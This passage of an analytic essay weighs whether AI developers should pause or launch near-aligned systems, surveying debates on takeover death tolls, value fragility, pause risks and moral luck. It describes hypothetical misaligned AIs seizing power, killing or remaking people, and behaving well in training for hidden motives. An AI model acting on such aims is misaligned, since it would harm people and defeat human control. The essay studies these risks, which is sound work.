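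In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the delay, Amodei (2026) also argues that Anthropic can make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without the company. It can do this by showing that careful practices are possible and pressing competitors to copy them, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When new recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to let the companies they turned down know, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that this method works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. He still thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might develop it first and because he believes developers can build AI safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he writes,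 it would stop.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example also leads others to race to superintelligence. He thinks the safety standard at the "top" is woefully inadequate, and notes that by Amodei's own account a company can pull others upwards from second place. This seems a strong objection, because it means Anthropic could exist without leading. Amodei says only that pulling others upwards works less well from behind. To justify leading, he would have to show that the extra influence reduces the risk by more than the extra speed increases it, and neither he nor Mowshowitz quantifies either effect.

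It also matters who chooses the baseline. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning it and asks whether the industry should police itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the proposed rules would protect large companies from smaller competitors. Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't refute the argument, since a rule can be good for both Anthropic and everyone else, but it is a reason to have someone outside the industry estimate how dangerous Anthropic's competitors are.

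### How a pause could backfire

The third option may be worse than it looks. Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm, but he gives no probabilities. In the two-year example, waiting would still carry less risk than launching at 40% unless everything on the list together had at least about a 27% chance of leading to the 95% disaster.

Several of the dangers arise because development might continue in secret, in less cooperative countries, or in military programmes that the rules exempt. The New Indian Express notes that the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests left out underground ones because nobody could detect them from a distance. It argues that a speed limit on AI would be similarly hard to check, since a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. Bostrom mentions a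 simpler arrangement, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed time and inspectors confirm that their biggest AI centres are idle. Inspectors can tell that a machine is off more easily than they can tell what it is computing, so a short, complete stop might be easier to enforce than the slower pace Amodei prefers, though it would still miss small or hidden centres.

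A pause could also come too early, so that people decide it was pointless and refuse another one when they need it. Amodei answers that today's systems are worth studying in a way that those of 2023 were not. Bostrom adds that people who warn of disaster may lose credibility if nobody listens and nothing happens. That is probably true, but it would be unfair, because even if they are right that the risk is 10%, nothing happens nine times out of ten.

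Another worry is that chips and algorithms would keep improving during the pause. If they became ten times more cost-effective, the first training run afterwards could be a tenfold jump, and society would have had no practice with the models in between. Developers could avoid the jump by resuming in smaller steps, but they would need rules for that too, just as competition restarted.

The longer exposure to other dangers matters less here. At Binder's higher figure of 0.3% a year, it adds about 0.6 percentage points over two years, far less than the 20 points saved. Bostrom also worries that a pause might cause a recession, lead to a strong apparatus of control, or turn some of its supporters to violence. These political risks are harder to measure, and some could come from racing too, since a government that thinks the winner takes everything has its own reasons to bring AI under military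 control. Bostrom acknowledges that even a failed campaign for a pause could do some good, such as by increasing funding for safety research.

The risks of a pause depend a good deal on who pauses. Bostrom is most worried about a permanent worldwide ban and least worried about a front-runner that uses up its own lead. A front-runner needs no treaty or inspectors, and its pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He says the leading developers are now only a few months apart, so such a pause would be short. But it would come during his "safety windfall", when he assumes the risk falls by 70% a year. At that rate, a developer with a three-month lead could reduce a 40% risk to about 30% before anyone overtook it. Even a company that can't make its rivals wait may therefore have a safer option than launching at once.

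## Is coming close to alignment a defence?

A developer that uses a three-month lead to cut its system's risk from 40% to 30% still launches a system with a 30% chance of killing everyone. Its engineers might answer that they have very nearly aligned it. They could mean that the remaining work is easy, that a system that escaped control would probably leave many people alive, or that nearly right values would produce a nearly good future. These claims are independent, and people who defend a risky launch sometimes switch from one to another.

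Engineers already use "near miss" to mean an accident that almost happened. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, earlier shuttles had returned safely, in part by luck, after rubber seals in their booster rockets burned partway through. In one case the damage reached a third of the depth at which a seal would fail, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the disaster, objected that the seals weren't designed to burn at all, so any burning meant that something was wrong.

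A developer that launches a system despite a 30% risk of disaster and harms nobody has had a near miss, in the sense that a disaster could have happened but didn't. That outcome is only mild evidence of safety, since a system with exactly that risk would harm nobody 70% of the time. A near miss in alignment is different, because the system is close to aligned but falls short, and people may die as a result.

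### Fifty-one percent and 23,000 runs

Soares thinks that anyone who can build a useful system with a less than 50% chance of causing mass deaths has probably solved most of the alignment problem, and should find it easy to make disaster far less likely. He compares this to finding a probabilistic circuit, which uses random bits and sometimes gives a wrong answer. If a circuit gives the right answer 51% of the time, he says, it's probably not that hard to do much better.

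For a circuit that answers yes or no, this is a theorem. Run it n times and take the majority answer. If the errors are independent, the chance that the majority is wrong is at most

e^(−2n × 0.01²),

where 0.01 is the circuit's edge over a coin toss. At about 23,000 runs this comes to 1%, so the majority is right at least 99% of the time. (The formula is cautious, and about 13,500 runs would actually be enough.)

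A developer cannot launch a superintelligence 23,000 times and keep the majority result. It could have thousands of copies of a system vote on each action before carrying it out, but the copies would come from the same training and might share the same flaw. Suppose there is a 30% chance that training gave every copy the wrong aims, and that otherwise each copy chooses correctly 73% of the time. A single copy is then right about 51% of the time, like the circuit. A few dozen votes raise this to nearly 70%, but more votes cannot raise it above 70%.

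One reader of Soares's post doubted that a 50% chance of killing everyone made sense, since a given system either would or wouldn't. Another replied that training starts from random numbers, and that half of the possible starting points might produce a safe system and the other half a deadly one. In that case the errors would be independent between training runs, and a developer would need two attempts on average to get a safe system. The developer would also need a way to recognise the safe system without launching it. Another reader guessed that Soares would name this as a main bottleneck, because researchers can barely inspect the internal reasoning of current systems.

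Soares's claim is more plausible when read as he meant it, as a description of how hard the research is rather than a proposal for a vote. Suppose only one in a million of the systems a team might build would be safe. Raising the odds of safety to even takes about twenty doublings, and getting from even odds to 99 to 1 takes fewer than seven more. A team that had come so far would clearly know something important about alignment. But reducing the risk from 50% to one in a million would take another twenty doublings, so the team would be nearly finished only if a risk of about 1% were acceptable. The later doublings could also be harder, if the easy problems get solved first.

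### A milestone, not a permission

If Soares is right that improvement is easy, launching at a 50% risk is indefensible. Suppose six more months would cut the risk to 5%. About 31 million people would die of ordinary causes in that time, but the delay would prevent at least 450 million of the 500 million or more expected deaths from a system exactly at the bar. Bostrom's formula also favours waiting in this case, even though it gives heavy weight to each year of delay. If research removed 90% of the remaining risk each year, the best delay under the formula would be about 1.7 years, and the system would launch at a 1% risk.

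If the system turns out to be hard to improve, the team has a system with a 50% risk and was not close to alignment in the sense Soares meant. It might still have reasons to launch. Launching immediately can be the better choice under Bostrom's formula when research barely reduces the risk, and a careless rival may leave no time to wait. But the launch would then have to be justified by the length of the lives at stake or the danger from the rival, not by the team's closeness to alignment.

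The bar makes sense as a research milestone. Someone who believes that alignment requires a mathematical proof may give up on it, or spend years on the wrong problem, and Soares was right to say that a real chance of survival would already be an enormous achievement. His post describes a point at which a team could reasonably expect quick results from further safety work. That is a reason to do the work before launching, and he never tells a team to launch at 49%.

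### Would a misaligned AI leave anyone alive?

Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* to explain why an AI truly indifferent to people would destroy them. The AI would have uses for the Earth's matter and energy, and people might build a rival to it. Christiano's estimate of roughly even odds that a takeover would kill billions comes from his reply to this post.

His main argument was that an AI would gain very little by killing everyone. He guessed that doing so would increase its resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. Most of that gain would come from speed, because expanding industry as fast as possible would make the Earth uninhabitable, and preventing this might delay the AI by about a month. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting animals they will never see. So even a very slight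 preference for human survival could be enough for an AI to spare people.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky calculates that a superintelligence would give up only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of its energy by leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight in a shell of solar collectors. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be $77. Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted, but he won't send it to you merely because he is rich. He also wouldn't gain much by trading with you unless you could sell him something he couldn't get more cheaply elsewhere. Yudkowsky was answering people who rely on the size of the solar system alone, and he seems plainly right against them. His dispute with Christiano is over whether the AI would care about humans at all.

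Christiano finds it strange to be confident that an AI wouldn't care even a little about people. The one intelligent species we know of cares a little about weaker creatures, and its preferences are messy enough for some kindness to survive easily. AI systems also learn from human writing, and developers reward them for treating people well. He concedes, however, that training could remove any kindness that got in the way of an AI's tasks. Evolution more or less stopped shaping people's motives once they became clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it grows more capable.

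Soares replied that an AI might care about us in a way we would hate. He said he might spend $5 to satisfy every fish's preferences, but not if the same $5 could turn the fish into creatures that understood friendship. An AI with a slight interest in people might likewise remake them, or grant wishes that ruined them, as a foolish teenager with unlimited power might ruin himself. Christiano answered that most people who want to help someone ask first, and stop if the person would rather be left alone. By the end, Soares said the exchange had moved him somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI would keep people around and warp them rather than kill them, which would mean fewer deaths but still a bad outcome.

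Katja Grace of AI Impacts questions an earlier step in the argument, that a misaligned AI would try to take over. Bostrom cites her 2022 essay *Counterarguments to the Basic AI Risk Case* among his reasons for thinking that some people might survive. Grace argues that many goals would give an AI little practical reason to take over the universe. A person who wants a promotion could in theory get it by conquering the world, but almost nobody tries. An AI with short-term or modest goals could be badly misaligned and still do limited damage. Yudkowsky answers that companies train AI systems to be tenacious because tenacious systems are more useful, and that if one company were content with an easygoing AI, another would build a more ambitious one.

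### Half of humanity

The most detailed estimate comes from Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He assumes that misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power and asks what would then kill people.

| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone | Deaths short of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid industrial growth | 15% | about a 10% chance that a large share of people die |
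| A motive to kill people or alter them drastically | 4% | about a 4% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, including failed attempts | 5% | perhaps a quarter of people on average, counting extinction |

The 5% and the quarter in the last row assume that industrial growth hasn't killed everyone. Altogether he puts extinction at about 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so the average toll is

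0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 50%.

He bases the figure for industrial growth on his guess that there is an 85% chance the AIs would care at least slightly about keeping people alive, and about a 20% chance that slight caring would fail anyway, for instance because several AIs were racing each other. But caring slightly does little to protect people during the takeover, when killing them could be useful. A weak AI might release a pandemic because it had no gentler way to win, so a more capable system could kill fewer people than a less capable one, even if both cared equally little.

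Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative. He also counts as deaths people whom an AI changes so much, without their consent, that they effectively become someone else. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, disagrees with him about intermediate death tolls. He expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, because people would fight back, and an AI could kill them incidentally only if it had disempowered them almost instantly. He estimates that a takeover would kill around 89% of people on average.

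If Christiano is right that a takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions, a system that is certain to take over would almost meet Soares's bar for safety without being aligned at all. Meeting the bar shows that a team has nearly solved alignment only if misaligned systems kill nearly everyone, as Soares and Yudkowsky believe. A defender of deployment therefore can't argue both that a system that meets the bar must be nearly aligned and that a misaligned system would probably spare billions.

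### What the survivors get

Bostrom's suggestion that people now alive could accept even a 100% chance of misalignment depends on how long the survivors would live. If a takeover would kill half of humanity, the survivors must average more than 80 further years, instead of the usual 40, for a guaranteed takeover to be worth it, even counting only life-years. With Levin's figure of 89% killed, they must average more than 360.

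One participant in the argument with Soares thought a trillionth of an AI's resources would be enough for a small utopia in which everyone now alive had a long and happy life. But Greenblatt points out that an AI could also boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, and an AI that kept people alive wouldn't necessarily cure their ageing.

In the timing model, the best delay depends heavily on how long the survivors live. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of being misaligned, falling by 5% a year, and misalignment kills half of humanity rather than everyone. If the survivors live out their ordinary 40 years, the best delay falls only slightly, from 8.8 years to 8.5. If they get the full 1,400 years, the best delay is zero. Partial survival therefore adds very little support to Bostrom's argument unless the misaligned AI also supplies the medicine expected from an aligned one, and nobody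 has given much reason to expect that.

The possibility of survivors matters even less to people who care about later generations. In Greenblatt's scenarios, humanity loses control of its future whether or not it dies out, and he thinks this would probably make the future much less good. He says people should act much the same whether a takeover would kill 25% of people or 90%. Christiano, whose estimate defenders of a risky launch might cite, says the probability of billions of deaths is unacceptably high whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%. He also cares a lot about whether humanity builds an excellent civilisation, not only about whether people live.

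### Nine digits out of ten

Yudkowsky argued in a 2009 essay, *Value Is Fragile*, that an AI with roughly human values need not create a roughly good future. He compares this to dialling nine of the ten digits in a friend's phone number correctly, which doesn't connect you to somebody who is 90% like your friend. He also imagines an AI that has learned nearly everything people care about except boredom. It might work out the single best experience a mind can have and then repeat it forever. Most people would find such a future close to worthless because it would have no variety, discovery or growth.

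Whether value works like this depends partly on how its ingredients combine. Suppose a good future needs ten ingredients, such as pleasure, friendship and variety, and that

V = (x₁ × x₂ × … × x₁₀)^(1/10),

where each x is the share of resources that goes to one ingredient. The best split gives each of them 10%. An AI that gave variety half its proper share, and divided the rest evenly, would lose only 2% of the value. If it gave variety a thousandth of its proper share it would lose about 45%, and if it left variety out altogether it would lose everything. Had the ingredients simply added up, with constant or diminishing returns to each, leaving one out would lose at most a tenth. So even on the fragile formula, an AI can make large mistakes about how much things matter, as long as it doesn't miss one completely.

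People already disagree about how much things matter, and Yudkowsky doesn't think that is fatal. In 2018 he wrote that he considered Christiano and another researcher, Carl Shulman, reasonably aligned, and would be pretty much okay with somebody giving either of them the keys to the universe in the expectation that the keys would be returned later. Their values can't match his exactly, but the danger he fears is a mind that lacks something every normal person has. The expected return of the keys matters too, since it leaves time to correct mistakes.

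Grace doubts that an AI would leave out something so basic. A description of a human face also seems fragile, because leaving out the nose ruins it and nobody could write down all the rules for drawing a convincing face. Yet image generators learned from examples to draw faces that people mistake for photographs. Human values might be learnable in the same way. The image generators are good evidence that a system can learn a complicated human concept, but weaker evidence about what happens when a powerful system pushes the concept to an extreme. A program that searches for the image with the highest possible score from a face detector often finds a pattern that no person would call a face.

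An AI can also learn what people value without wanting it. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares rejects the hope that human values have "pretty-wide basins", which would let a developer instil them in an AI without aiming exactly. He argues that kindness benefited our ancestors, but that a creature could have gained the same benefits in many other ways without being kind. An AI may likewise behave well in training for some other motive. Systems that learn mostly by imitating people may pick up more of our motives than this argument implies. But developers now also train them heavily by trial and error on difficult tasks, where imitation matters less.

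Neither side can point to a case that settles the question, because nobody has yet built a system that could reshape the world according to its values. Christiano's examples of human kindness and Grace's example of faces make it hard to believe that every small error destroys everything. But they don't show which errors are small, and a developer would need to know that to claim that its system has nearly the right values.

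### When closer is worse

Brian Tomasik, a writer who prioritises preventing suffering, thinks that a slightly misaligned AI could be worse than a completely misaligned one. In *Astronomical Suffering from Slightly Misaligned Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he argues that an AI whose goals had nothing to do with people would have little reason to create minds like ours, while one with almost human values might create vast numbers of them. If the remaining error concerned how those minds felt, they could suffer on an enormous scale.

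*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports a harmless example of this. Researchers at OpenAI were training the language model GPT-2 to write text that people liked, but a programming mistake reversed the sign of the reward and happened to keep the writing fluent. Raters had been told to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else while the researchers were asleep. It became very good at writing what people had asked it not to write because nearly every part of the training worked. If every part had failed, the output would probably have been gibberish.

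A calculation shows how getting closer could lower expected value. Count an aligned future as +100, a complete miss as 0 and a terrible near miss as −100. One developer has a 40% chance of an aligned future and otherwise misses completely, which gives an expected value of 40. A second developer has done more alignment work. It has a 45% chance of an aligned future, a 20% chance of a terrible near miss and a 35% chance of a complete miss, so its expected value is

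0.45 × 100 − 0.20 × 100 = 25.

The second developer is more likely to succeed, but its launch is the worse gamble. That would be true even if a near miss were only just over a quarter as bad as success is good.

Those numbers are made up, and most near misses might be mild. A future with slightly too little variety is very different from a future of torment, and only a rather specific kind of error would lead to torment. A complete miss could also involve suffering. Greenblatt mentions that an AI might mistreat people to threaten someone who cares about them, although he thinks any active wish to harm people is unlikely. But even a small probability of a future worse than extinction matters a lot if the future is vast, and it matters more to the risk-averse chooser Pettigrew describes.

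Yudkowsky has argued that developers should keep an early AGI far from any design that could produce something worse than death if one part failed. An AI built for a single engineering task may not need a detailed model of human happiness, and without one it is less likely to get human happiness catastrophically wrong. One reader of Soares's post similarly suggested that it might be better if an AI that builds nanotechnology couldn't think about its operators or the wider world at all, though another wondered how such an AI could cope when something unexpected happened. Such a system isn't meant to be close to human values, so the developer would have to defend it by showing that its limits hold.

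### Fewer deaths than feared

Suppose a developer launches a system that it thinks has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and the system kills 900 million people and then leaves the rest alone. The developer points out that 8.2 billion could have died. Whether that excuses anything depends on moral luck, the term philosophers take from Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel for the way things outside a person's control affect how we judge that person.

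The fact that 900 million people died rather than all 8.2 billion does not excuse the developer, whether or not results affect blame. Nagel gives the example of someone who carelessly leaves a bath running with a baby in it. As they run up the stairs, they know that if the baby has drowned they have done something awful, and that otherwise they have only been careless. Yet what they did is the same in both cases. Some philosophers conclude that we should blame them equally, whatever they find. On that view, the developer's conduct was as bad as it would have been if everyone had died, or if nobody had. Others think that results do affect blame. On their view, the developer is responsible for 900 million deaths, which is far more than anyone has been responsible for before.

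An expected death toll is an average over good and bad outcomes, so the developer had already counted the milder ones when it decided to launch. If the launch was unjustified on those odds, the developer can't defend it afterwards by pointing to a result that was better than the average.

The excuse would be much better if a careless rival had been about to kill everyone, because the launch would then have saved 7.3 billion people. But the developer's justification would depend on what would have happened without the launch, and it would have been just as good beforehand, when nobody knew how many people would die. Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would try to console him, but we would think less of him if he accepted the consolation too quickly. Similarly, a developer that was right to launch would still owe the families of the dead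 more than an explanation that it had expected a worse outcome.
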